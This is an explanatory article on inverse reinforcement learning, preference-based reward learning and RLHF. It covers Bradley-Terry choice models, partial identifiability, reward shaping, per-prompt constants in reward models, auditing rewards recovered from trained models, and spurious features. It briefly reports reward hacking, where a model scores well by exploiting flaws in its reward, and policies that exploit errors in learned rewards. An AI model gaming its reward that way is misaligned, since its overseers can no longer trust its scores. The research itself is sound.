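# What inverse reinforcement learning and preference-based robot learning teach about AI that follows instructions

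## Reward learning before language models

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with inferring what people want from what they do, choose or say. It took shape in the late 1990s and 2000s, when engineers could already build machines that pursued a goal well but often struggled to specify the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the goal from observed behaviour, while preference-based reward learning infers it from choices between alternatives. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training the large language models behind present-day chatbots to follow requests, descends directly from this work. It has many of the same difficulties, even though users can state their requests in ordinary words.

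### A robot and a cup

Suppose the owner of a household robot wants a cup moved from the kitchen to the bathroom. A *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, here the robot's position, the direction it faces and the cup's location. An *action* is one thing the robot can do in a state, such as stepping forward, turning or grasping. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A *reward function* assigns a number to each outcome or step, with higher numbers for more desirable ones. Here it might give 10 when the cup is in the bathroom and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

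In ordinary reinforcement learning, the engineer supplies a scoring rule, called the reward, and the machine searches for a policy, or way of behaving, that scores well. But a rule like "10 for the cup in the bathroom" leaves out most of what the owner cares about, including the tea still in the cup and the cat asleep in the doorway. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts from behaviour and looks for the scoring rule that would explain it.

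Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning. More than one reward function can make an observed policy optimal, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the set of all such functions and derived three algorithms for the problem. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned to tasks like driving, where a good driver trades off several things at once but could not say exactly how. They assumed that the expert maximises a weighted sum of known features, and gave an algorithm for learning the task on that assumption.

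Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allowed for noisy and imperfect behaviour, such as a driver's wrong turn, by giving every possible trajectory a probability that rises exponentially with its reward. Poor routes are therefore unlikely but still possible. They fitted the model to 100,000 miles of drivers' GPS records and could use it to guess a driver's destination from the first part of a journey.

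### Two formulas for human choice

The general form of that assumption is Boltzmann rationality. A person facing a set of options picks option a with probability

P(a) = exp(β · r(a)) / Σ exp(β · r(b))

where r is the reward, the sum runs over every option b, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better ones. At β = 0 the choice is random. As β grows, the best option wins nearly every time. With only two options, A and B, the formula shrinks to the Bradley-Terry model:

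P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B))))

If β is 1 and A is worth 1 more than B, the chance that the person prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and no gap gives 50%. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding 100 to every reward doesn't change them.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives one derivation of this curve. It assumes that a person perceives the reward of each option plus a random error, and picks the option with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the result is exactly the two-option formula with β = 1. Researchers first used models of this family to describe how people tell sensory stimuli apart and how they choose transport in cities. People depart from the formulas in systematic ways, but the formulas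 are convenient, and nearly everything that follows depends on them.

Researchers also began to learn rewards from a second kind of data, people's comparisons between attempts at a task. A demonstration requires somebody who can do the task, and few people can steer a jointed robot arm well. Most can watch two attempts and pick the better one. In 2012 Riad Akrour and colleagues built an agent that learned from a person's comparisons of its latest attempt with the best so far. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues fitted a neural network to people's choices between short clips of simulated robots and video games, using the Bradley-Terry model to turn choices into rewards. They then trained agents to score well on that network.

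Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic applied this method to text. Annotators write good answers, and the language model learns to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning). Raters then choose the better of two responses from the model, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy. Comparisons were appealing in large part because they cost less than written answers. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, note that asking users to write ideal responses at scale is prohibitively expensive, while most people can choose the better of two.

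### Commands as rewards

Some roboticists tried to connect language to rewards well before chatbots. Earlier systems translated a command into a sequence of robot actions that often suited only one situation. In *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015) instead used demonstrations of commands to learn which reward function each command stood for, and left the robot to find its own actions. The learned links between commands and rewards carried over to new environments, and to a robot with different actions from the one used in training.

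That system needed people to design its possible reward functions by hand. *From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) replaced the hand-designed part with a neural network that takes a command and a view of the surroundings and outputs a reward. Fu and colleagues expected rewards to transfer to new environments better than policies. Their project page gives the example of two mazes and the command "go to the green star". The reward is the same in both mazes, but an agent using a policy copied from one to the other walks into a wall. Similarly, a reward for "go to the fruit bowl" can be little more than a fruit-bowl detector, while a policy for the same command needs a new route in every house.

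The test used 1,413 tasks in 76 simulated house layouts, with commands such as "move the cup to the bathroom". Each training task came with ten demonstrations. The algorithm works out the best policy under its current reward, then raises the reward in places the demonstrations visit more often than the policy does and lowers it in places the policy visits more often. One baseline was a network of nearly the same design that learned to copy the optimal actions directly. Another was GAIL, which trains a classifier to tell expert behaviour from the learner's. The test used that classifier's output as the reward.

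| Success rate, per cent | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| GAIL with an exact planner | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
| Reward learned by IRL | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Network fitted to the true reward | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

The learned reward kept over half of its success in new houses, while the copied policy kept about a fifth. The copied policy did badly even in the houses it trained on, so this comparison slightly overstates the reward's advantage in transfer. The GAIL row is clearer evidence because the two methods do equally well in training and the IRL reward does better in new houses.

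A larger limitation is that the reward-based figures come from a planner that is given the full layout of each house. When the robot had to learn by trial and error from the IRL reward, success in new houses fell to 8.0%, about the same as the copied policy. Part of the problem is exploration, since even the network fitted to the true reward reached only 9.2%. Adding a term that steers the robot towards the goal raised success to 57.5% with that network, but only to 14.9% with the IRL reward. Fu and colleagues suggest that small spurious bumps in the learned reward cause this gap. A planner can find the large reward at the goal despite the bumps, but a robot that has not yet reached the goal follows them.

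The setting was also tidier than real instruction-following, because a computer calculated the demonstrations and a template produced the commands. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* (Zhou and Small, 2021) used navigation instructions, averaging 29 words, that people had written for routes through 90 real indoor environments. A standard IRL method did only slightly better than copying the demonstrations until Zhou and Small added a component that generates more instructions to fit a given trajectory. The case for learning rewards rather than policies is good in principle, but in practice it depends on a good planner and enough varied language.

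### From houses to text

The old terms apply fairly directly to language models. Sun and van der Schaar use the prompt "The color of the sky" as a starting state. The model adds "is", then "blue", and each added word produces a new state.

| Household robot | Language model |
|---|---|
| Starting state | The prompt |
| Later state | The prompt plus the text so far |
| Action | The next token (a word or piece of a word) |
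| Trajectory | The full response |
| Policy | The language model |
| Reward function | The reward model |
| Demonstrator | An annotator who writes an answer, or a rater who chooses between two |

Zeng and colleagues mostly treat the whole response as one action, which makes the choice formulas simpler to apply. Whether or not the response is treated this way, nobody supplies the reward. For most requests, no outside signal shows that a response is good, the way a win does in chess.

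The last row of the table is the loosest match. A demonstrator shows what good behaviour looks like. A rater only picks from what somebody puts on the screen, and a better answer that the model never produced never comes up. The house itself has no real counterpart in plain text either, because adding a token to a sentence always has the same effect. A reward model has to carry over to new prompts, where Fu's had to carry over to new floor plans as well. (Models that browse the web or run code get an unpredictable environment back.)

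A language system infers what people want at three points. In training, developers fit a reward model to the pooled choices of many raters, which yields a general standard for responses before any particular user is involved. Later, when a user types an instruction, the model has to work out what this person wants from these words. It usually goes straight from words to response without a reward function, which makes it the kind of language-conditioned policy that Fu's group argued against, though with far more training. Finally, the model can ask the user. One of the simulated houses in Fu and colleagues' study had two beds, so a command to take something "to the bed" did not settle where to go, but they left the possibility of asking out of the study. Asking lets a system choose what evidence it gets, which neither fitting a reward model to raters' choices nor reading an instruction allows.

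### Is RLHF a kind of inverse reinforcement learning?

Recent surveys classify RLHF as a form of IRL. Sun and van der Schaar include both RLHF and direct preference optimization (DPO) because, they argue, both infer an underlying objective from human feedback. DPO adjusts the language model directly from raters' choices, without a separate reward model.

Zeng and colleagues go further and derive one from the other. IRL looks for a reward under which the expert's response is likely among all possible responses. If the policy maximises reward while paying a penalty for straying from a reference model, the probability of response y to prompt x is proportional to

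π_ref(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

where π_ref is the reference model's own probability. (Zeng and colleagues write the constant the other way up, as 1/β.) Now cut the menu down to two responses. If the reference model gives both the same probability, π_ref cancels and what remains is Bradley-Terry. Reward modelling in RLHF is then IRL with two options and a uniform reference.

Real reference models are far from uniform. If one response starts out ten times as probable as the other, the formula adds ln 10, about 2.3, in its favour, on the scale of β times reward. Standard reward modelling has no such term, so the two methods are related but match exactly only in the special case of a uniform reference model.

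One promised benefit of IRL is fewer errors on long tasks. A policy that merely copies an expert can drift into situations the expert never met, and the classic bound on its mistakes grows with the square of the task's length. The bound grows only linearly if the learner instead practises on states it reaches itself, with an expert labelling the right action in each. IRL also has the learner practise on its own behaviour, so it should drift less. This theoretical advantage is less settled than it first looks, because Zeng and colleagues also cite a newer result in which exactly minimising the ordinary fine-tuning loss gives guarantees that do not worsen with length, though nobody can minimise that loss exactly for a neural network.

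Sceptics object, more basically, that RLHF was meant to let people define tasks they cannot demonstrate and to improve on the demonstrations, not to imitate anyone. On this view, some of its gains may come simply from the model practising on its own outputs, whatever the reward. The term "IRL" has also arguably become so broad that it excludes little, since Zeng and colleagues treat even supervised fine-tuning, which is plain imitation, as a special case of their IRL approach.

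The best answer to the sceptics is to learn a reward from demonstrations alone, which the IRL view suggests and the usual recipe lacks. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier et al., 2024) found that IRL-based training kept a model's responses more diverse while maximising task performance. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) treated each response as a trajectory and described it by eight features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish 4,000 demonstrations from a small model's responses, and used the classifier's score as the reward.

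Fine-tuning on the demonstrations gave a model that beat the original in 79.0% of decided comparisons. Reinforcement learning on the inferred reward raised this to 85.8%. A control model had the same training on its own outputs, but its reward was the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Its win rate fell to 73.8%, so training on its own outputs does not explain the gain by itself. DPO reached 82.0%, close enough to 85.8% for the confidence intervals to overlap. Without fine-tuning first, the inferred reward did no better than the plain average (72.1% against 72.4%). The demonstrations therefore contained information that imitation had missed, at least for a model of three billion parameters with another AI as judge. The demonstrations also came from an AI, GPT-5.1, which wrote all 4,000 answers.

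## What demonstrations and comparisons can reveal about a reward

Even with an endless record of every choice the robot's owner makes while carrying cups around the house, a researcher could not work out the owner's reward function exactly, because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. An extreme example is a reward of 0 for everything, which makes all policies equally good and so fits any demonstration. Researchers call this problem partial identifiability. Unlike the errors that come from having too little data, it cannot be reduced by collecting more data of the same kind.

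Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how precisely each common kind of data can identify a reward function. They treat a data source as a function f that maps a reward function R to the unlimited data a person with that reward would generate. If f(R1) = f(R2), no algorithm can tell R1 from R2 using that source. Reward functions that produce the same data form a group, and the best an algorithm can do is find the group containing the person's reward function. The algorithm's design determines which member of that group it returns.

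Often this is harmless. Let g stand for the intended use, for example working out the best policy for a robot. The data are good enough for that use if, for every pair of reward functions,

f(R1) = f(R2) implies g(R1) = g(R2)

Whether delivering a cup earns a reward of 10 or 20 makes no difference if the robot only needs the best route to the bathroom, but it might matter if the robot has to weigh the delivery against waking the cat.

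### Potential shaping

Some changes to a reward never alter the best policy, and the best known of them is potential shaping. It involves discounting, which makes later rewards count for less. With a discount of γ = 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90% as much, and a reward two steps later for 81%. The discounted total is the *return*. To shape a reward, choose any number Φ(s) for each state s (0 for states where the task ends), and replace the reward for going from s to s′ with

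R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In effect, the robot gains extra reward when it enters a state and loses the same amount when it leaves. Suppose the cup goes from the kitchen to the hall and then to the bathroom, where the task ends, and that the hall has a potential of 5 and the other two rooms have 0.

| | Kitchen to hall | Hall to bathroom | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
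| Shaped reward | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 | 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 |

Pacing back and forth doesn't increase the total reward either. A trip to the hall and back to the kitchen yields 0 under the original reward, and 4.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = 0 under the shaped one. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Yet the two rewards seem to describe different owners, one who wants the cup in the bathroom and one who is nearly as pleased when it reaches the hall.

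The two rewards can lead to different behaviour when the discount changes. Suppose the robot could also end the task at once by putting the cup on a kitchen shelf, for a reward of 6. With a discount of 0.9, both rewards favour the bathroom, by 9 to 6. With a discount of 0.5, the bathroom is worth 5 under the original reward and 7 under the shaped one, so the robot would shelve the cup under the original reward and deliver it under the shaped one. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that if the demonstrator discounts the next step differently from the robot, then for any reward there is another that explains the demonstrations equally well but has different optimal policies for the robot.

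### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues proved results for many kinds of data, and the table gives the main ones. All of these results assume unlimited data and a correct model of how the person chooses. The last column applies to a robot that stays in the environment where the data came from.

| Data | What stays open | Enough to find an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same best actions in every state | Yes |
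| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action while its average stays the same | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of any pieces of a trajectory | Nothing, for steps that can actually happen | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and the rewards of steps the robot can never reach | Yes |
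| Noiseless comparisons of any pieces of a trajectory | At least the overall scale. In some environments, any change that keeps the order of the step rewards and keeps zeros at zero | Not always |

An owner who always takes the best route shows which route is best, but not whether it is better by 0.1 or by 1,000. Even the ranking is clear only if the owner sometimes takes each of the equally good routes. Otherwise an unused route might be worse or just as good, and a reward of 0 for everything becomes possible again.

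A Boltzmann-rational owner gives away more, because the frequency of a mistake depends on its cost. Noisy comparisons can reveal the most of all. To find the reward of a single step, ask the rater many times to choose between that step and nothing happening. If P is the share of times the rater picks the step, the Bradley-Terry formula gives

R = (1/β) · ln(P / (1 − P))

With β = 1, if a rater picks the step 73% of the time, its inferred reward is about 1, and if they pick it half the time, its inferred reward is 0. Repeating this calculation for every possible step recovers the whole reward function.

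A rater who makes mistakes can reveal more about a reward than one who never does. A perfectly reliable rater picks the better trajectory every time, whether the gap in return is 0.1 or 100, so the choices only rank the trajectories. A Boltzmann-rational rater errs more often when the gap is small, so the error rate over enough repetitions gives the size of the gap. This advantage disappears if the errors have some other, unknown form. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if the rater's attention and default choice can vary from pair to pair, any reward can produce the same choice frequencies.

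A ranking of outcomes is enough for choosing between guaranteed outcomes, but not for choosing between risks. Suppose a rater prefers a cup in the bathroom to a cup left in the kitchen, and prefers either to a broken cup. Rewards of 10, 4 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 10, 6 and 0. Suppose also that the only route to the bathroom is slippery, and the robot is equally likely to deliver the cup or break it. The attempt is worth 5 on average, so the robot should make it if leaving the cup in the kitchen is worth 4, but not if it is worth 6. Raters could settle this by also comparing gambles. Skalse and colleagues showed that comparisons of gambles between whole trajectories determine the reward except for its overall scale, potential shaping with the same potential for all starting states, and the rewards of unreachable steps.

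The rater's order fails the pass-or-fail test above. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this test is hard to check in practice and ignores how bad the failure is. They would have the robot calculate each option's largest possible loss under any reward that fits the data, then choose the option for which that loss is smallest. Suppose further evidence showed that a cup in the kitchen is worth somewhere between 4 and 10. Leaving it there would then lose at most 1 compared with the best choice, while taking the slippery route could lose 5. The robot should leave the cup, even though the exact reward is still unknown. Sometimes even the safest option has a large possible loss, and then the choice is between collecting more feedback and accepting a weaker guarantee.

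### Moving to a new house

A main argument for learning rewards rather than policies was that a reward should carry over to a new environment. Skalse and colleagues proved a discouraging theorem about how this transfer is affected by the second ambiguity of Boltzmann-rational behaviour, in which reward can be shifted between the possible results of an action.

Suppose carrying a full cup down the hall ends in a spill 20% of the time. An owner's decision to carry the cup depends only on the average reward. Three quite different rewards give the same average of 2, but their averages differ in a house with a more slippery floor, where half the trips end in a spill.

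| | No spill | Spill | Average, old floor | Average, new floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's true reward | 5 | −10 | 2 | −2.5 |
| Alternative | 0 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Another alternative | −10 | 50 | 2 | 20 |

A robot that learned either alternative would carry full cups across the new floor, even though the owner would rather it didn't. By the theorem, the error can be arbitrarily large. Whatever average reward we choose for the new floor, the rewards for a spill and for no spill have to satisfy two equations, one for each floor, and these always have a solution if the probabilities differ. The same argument works for every action whose results have different probabilities in the new environment, so the demonstrations put no limit on what the learned reward implies about those actions.

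Comparisons can reveal more here, because a rater who sees one trip with a spill and one without can say directly which is worse. Demonstrations of the decision to set out don't contain that judgement. But even comparisons don't help with situations that never arise in the old house.

The theorem also relies on rewards that depend on the next state, meaning where the action leads. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, it can't be shifted between the action's possible results, so this ambiguity vanishes. Many papers assume such a reward for convenience, but this is an assumption about the person. In the example, it would mean that the owner's reward for a trip is the same whether or not the tea spills. A designer can avoid this by making "tea on the floor" a state with its own reward, as long as the data cover that state.

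Potential shaping remains in any case, but it does more harm when the reward does not depend on the next state, s′. In the shaping formula, Φ(s′) depends on where the robot ends up, so the potentials added and subtracted at successive steps still cancel in a new environment. A reward that leaves out s′ can include only the average of Φ(s′) under the old transition probabilities, which is wrong when those probabilities change.

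These results rule out a guarantee that a learned reward will transfer well, but a particular algorithm may still return one that does. The reward that Fu's group learned partly carried over to new houses, but the network's design and the variety of training houses contributed to that success along with the demonstrations.

### Watching the same person in several places

A person who always takes the stairs at home, where the lift is slow, may enjoy climbing or hate waiting. Watching the same person in a building with a fast lift would help show which. The classical remedy for partial identifiability, where behaviour fits more than one reward, is likewise to observe the same agent in a different environment.

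Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that acts for the same person in a series of tasks. Whenever the agent does worse than the person would have done, the person demonstrates the right behaviour. If the agent can choose the tasks, it can identify the reward efficiently, apart from its scale and an added constant. If it can't choose them, the number of times the person has to correct it still has an upper limit.

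Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that demonstrations from two environments can determine a reward up to an added constant if the environments' dynamics or discounts differ in the right way. The two demonstrators must have the same reward and a form of noisy rationality close to Boltzmann rationality. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an intuitive version of the condition on the environments. Identification fails if some shaping in one environment and another shaping in the other produce the same shaped reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the result of Cao and colleagues assumes the reward does not depend on the next state.

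Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into a test that a computer can run. In an environment with N states, one demonstrator leaves N free numbers, one for each state, so two demonstrators leave 2N. Because both have the same reward, each state and action also gives an equation relating these numbers. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2N − 1, so that they determine all but one of the free numbers. In a grid of 100 squares, two demonstrators were enough when one's moves went astray with probability 0.4 and the other's with probability 0.2. Two demonstrators who differed only in their discount factors were also enough.

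Rolland and colleagues also found a case in which no number of demonstrators is enough. It arises whenever the state includes something that changes regardless of what the demonstrator does, such as the weather. An owner may be happier on sunny days but cannot affect the weather, so the owner's behaviour never reveals how much sunshine is worth to them.

A learned reward can still be useful in these cases. In a windy version of the grid with 400 states, the wind made the reward unidentifiable. But any reward that fitted four demonstrators, each in a different wind, also gave the optimal policy for other winds, and adding more demonstrators brought no further improvement. Knowing the right features also helps. In a model of a firm whose productivity varied for reasons beyond its control, the reward was unidentifiable in general, but it became exactly identifiable once the researchers specified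 that it was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment.

### The free constant in a reward model

A chatbot's response cannot change the prompt it answers, so a reward bonus that depends only on the prompt has no effect on which response is best. Raters' choices can't reveal such a bonus, because in ordinary RLHF data both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between their scores. A developer could add 10 to every score for one prompt and subtract 3 from every score for another without changing the predicted choices.

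The noise in raters' choices does not remove this constant. The proof that noisy comparisons can determine the exact reward relies on comparisons between a step and nothing happening, which RLHF raters don't normally make.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent when, for some function f of the prompt x alone,

r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x)

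Equivalent rewards predict the same choices and lead to the same optimal policy under the usual RLHF objective. That policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)). Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt multiplies this quantity by the same factor for every response, so the probabilities do not change.

The constant matters once somebody reads a score by itself. Two reward models might give these scores:

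| | Prompt 1, response A | Prompt 1, response B | Prompt 2, response A | Prompt 2, response B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second reward model | 12 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

With β = 1, both reward models predict that raters prefer response A 88% of the time on prompt 1 and 73% of the time on prompt 2. Both also give A the highest score on each prompt. Suppose a developer blocks every response that scores below 0.5. The filter blocks response B on both prompts if it uses the first reward model, but lets through response B on prompt 1 if it uses the second. If that response is dangerous medical advice, the difference is serious, and further comparisons within each prompt would never show which filter is right.

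| Use of the scores | Does the constant cancel? |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of several responses to one prompt | Yes |
| Predicting which of two responses to one prompt a rater will prefer | Yes |
| Training a model with a penalty for drift, one response per prompt | Yes |
| Comparing two models' average scores on the same prompts | Yes |
| Comparing two models' average scores on different prompts | No |
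| Blocking or flagging responses below a cutoff | No |
| Finding the prompts on which a model does worst | No |
| Adding up separate scores for each turn of a conversation | No |

Conversations are a special case because the model's replies influence the later prompts. Suppose one opening reply tends to lead the user to prompt 1 and another to prompt 2. With the second reward model, adding up the scores for each turn would strongly favour the opening that leads to prompt 1, only because of an arbitrary 10 points. Scoring whole conversations that share a first prompt avoids this.

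*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration step, which converts scores into probabilities, before using them for safety filters or to route requests between models. Calibration needs new information, such as labels that mark individual responses as acceptable or not. Some developers instead shift the scores to average 0 for each prompt. This makes training steadier, but it sets the constant by convention. Both reward models above would then give the answers to prompt 1 scores of 1 and −1, and two terrible answers to another prompt could get the same scores.

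In practice a single neural network scores all prompts, so its constants won't be random. It may well give low scores to rude answers whatever the question. But the comparisons don't test whether a score of 2 on a coding prompt is as good as a 2 on a medical one. *ResponseRank* (2025) discusses the underlying condition, which is that Bradley-Terry scores are comparable across a set of items only if comparisons link all the items. If raters compare code with code and prose with prose but never one with the other, the data give no basis for comparing scores across the two. Raters could supply the missing links by comparing responses to different prompts, although such comparisons are awkward to make.

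### Recovering the reward from a trained model

The same mathematics works in reverse. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives

r(x, y) = (1/β) · ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + c(x)

where c(x) is the constant for each prompt. (Rafailov and colleagues write β the other way up.) Suppose training raised the probability of one response from 10% to 40% and left another at 20%. The reward of the first is then higher by ln 4, or about 1.4, divided by β. An auditor with access to both models could therefore read off the reward, apart from the constants, if training had reached the exact optimum. Real training doesn't, and an outside auditor may see only the text that a model writes. Several groups have tried to recover the reward from such text with IRL.

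In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested whether they could recover a reward they already knew from a model's output. They trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then fitted a new reward to score non-toxic text from the trained model above toxic text from the original. On 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, the recovered reward classified 84.15% correctly for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger.

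They also used the recovered rewards to train the original models again. For the smaller model, the measured probability of toxic output was 12.38% at the start, 6.71% after training on the true reward and 6.15% after training on the recovered one. For the larger model, the figures were 23.65%, 22.16% and 22.29%. The smaller model's result is fairly good evidence that the recovered reward was useful, but the larger model's result is weak evidence because even the true reward hardly reduced toxicity.

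The results clearly showed partial identifiability. Fitting produced 60 versions of the smaller model's reward, one after each pass through the data. Eight of them separated toxic from non-toxic text about equally well, with F1 scores above 0.80 (F1 combines two kinds of error into one number, and 1 is perfect). But some of the eight gave toxic text large penalties, while others mainly gave non-toxic text large bonuses. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength, since a developer can choose the version that suits the task. That is reasonable if the goal is a usable toxicity score, but it is less reassuring for an auditor who wants to know what a model's developers trained it to do, because the answer would depend on which version the auditor chose.

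In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the ambiguity by concentrating on hard cases. For each of several small models, they collected 20,000 pairs of responses, one from before the model was detoxified and one from after. As it fits the reward, their algorithm selects pairs that the current reward ranks incorrectly or scores almost equally. A separate part of the reward model then trains on those pairs under stricter requirements, such as a larger gap between the two scores. When they retrained a model with 360 million parameters, its toxicity rate was about 6% with this reward, 9% with a reward from standard IRL and 4% with the true reward.

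They also measured how far each recovered reward was from the true one, on a model with 410 million parameters. The measure ignores differences in shift and scale, and gives 0 for a perfect match and 2 for exact opposites. Each method had a maximum-margin form, which requires the preferred response to outscore the other by a fixed amount, and a maximum-entropy form, which uses a Bradley-Terry-style likelihood.

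| Method | F1 | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Standard, maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Hard cases found with true labels, maximum margin | 0.749 | 0.669 |
| Hard cases found with true labels, maximum entropy | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Hard cases found from score gaps, maximum margin | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Hard cases found from score gaps, maximum entropy | 0.802 | 0.822 |

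The last two rows have the best classification scores but lie furthest from the true reward. Patel and colleagues describe the score-gap version as the most faithful, but their own figures show the opposite. They prove that stricter requirements shrink the set of rewards that fit, but this is an improvement only if the true reward stays in the set, and it may not. The algorithm treats the detoxified model's response as the better one in every pair. When that response is the more toxic one, the true reward violates the requirement, and extra weight on such pairs pushes the inferred reward away from the true one.

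*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) uses Bayesian IRL to estimate a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward, so that an auditor can see which parts of the objective are still uncertain. *IR³* (2026) breaks a recovered reward into features to look for signs of reward hacking, where a model scores well by exploiting flaws in its reward.

One reason to recover a reward is to predict what a model will do in a new situation, but even the right reward may not be enough for that. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how each affects patients' blood pressure and outcomes. Some new patients also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two internal models of cause and effect fit everything the AI has seen. Under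 one, the average outcome for the new patients is 0.2 with the first treatment and 0.8 with the second. Under the other, it is 0.8 with the first and 0.4 with the second. An observer who has watched every past decision and knows what the AI maximises still cannot tell which treatment it will choose for these patients.

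## Rewards that fit the data for the wrong reasons

Some ambiguity about a reward would remain even with unlimited data, such as the arbitrary constant that a reward model can add for each prompt, but a learned reward often goes wrong simply because the data are few or all alike. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box big enough to store toys. In every comparison, the rater picks a large red box over a small blue one. The rater cares about size, but colour predicts the choices just as well. Colour here is a spurious feature, a property that is correlated with good outcomes in the training data but is not what the person cares about.

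A few comparisons between a large blue box and a small red one would help, but a million more comparisons of the same two boxes would not.

### How a spurious feature gets in

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features, size (1 for large, 0 for small) and redness (1 for red, 0 for blue). The large red box scores the sum of the two weights, and the small blue box scores 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, only that sum affects the predicted choices, so very different weights with the same sum fit the data equally well.

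| Weight on size | Weight on redness | Chance of picking large red over small blue | Chance of picking large blue over small red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

Which row the robot learns depends on the network and the training procedure. If the robot sees through a camera, colour may well be easier to learn than size.

The usual check on a learned reward is to hold back some of the comparisons and see how many it predicts correctly. This check can't separate the three rows, because the held-back comparisons contain the same large red boxes. Even if the correlation were imperfect, with the colours swapped in one comparison in a hundred, a reward based on colour alone would still get 99% right.

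Optimising the reward is a much harsher test. Training a policy means searching for the behaviour that scores highest, so a reward with a weight on redness will lead the search to red boxes of any size. More generally, a learned reward equals the true reward plus some error, and the search tends to find behaviour for which the error is large and positive. That behaviour tends to be unlike anything in the training data, because no comparisons covered it and kept its error small.

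### High test scores and failed robots

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in simulation. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to reach a target; in Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth; and in Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward, so a computer could supply the preferences. They made 324 trajectories by mixing an expert policy with varying amounts of random action, labelled all 52,326 pairs, and fitted a neural network reward function to the labels. Then they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

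| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor training of the policy could produce the same failures, so Tien and colleagues also scored both policies with the learned reward. The failed policy scored higher in all three tasks (277 against 124 in Feeding), so the failures came from the learned reward and not from poor training.

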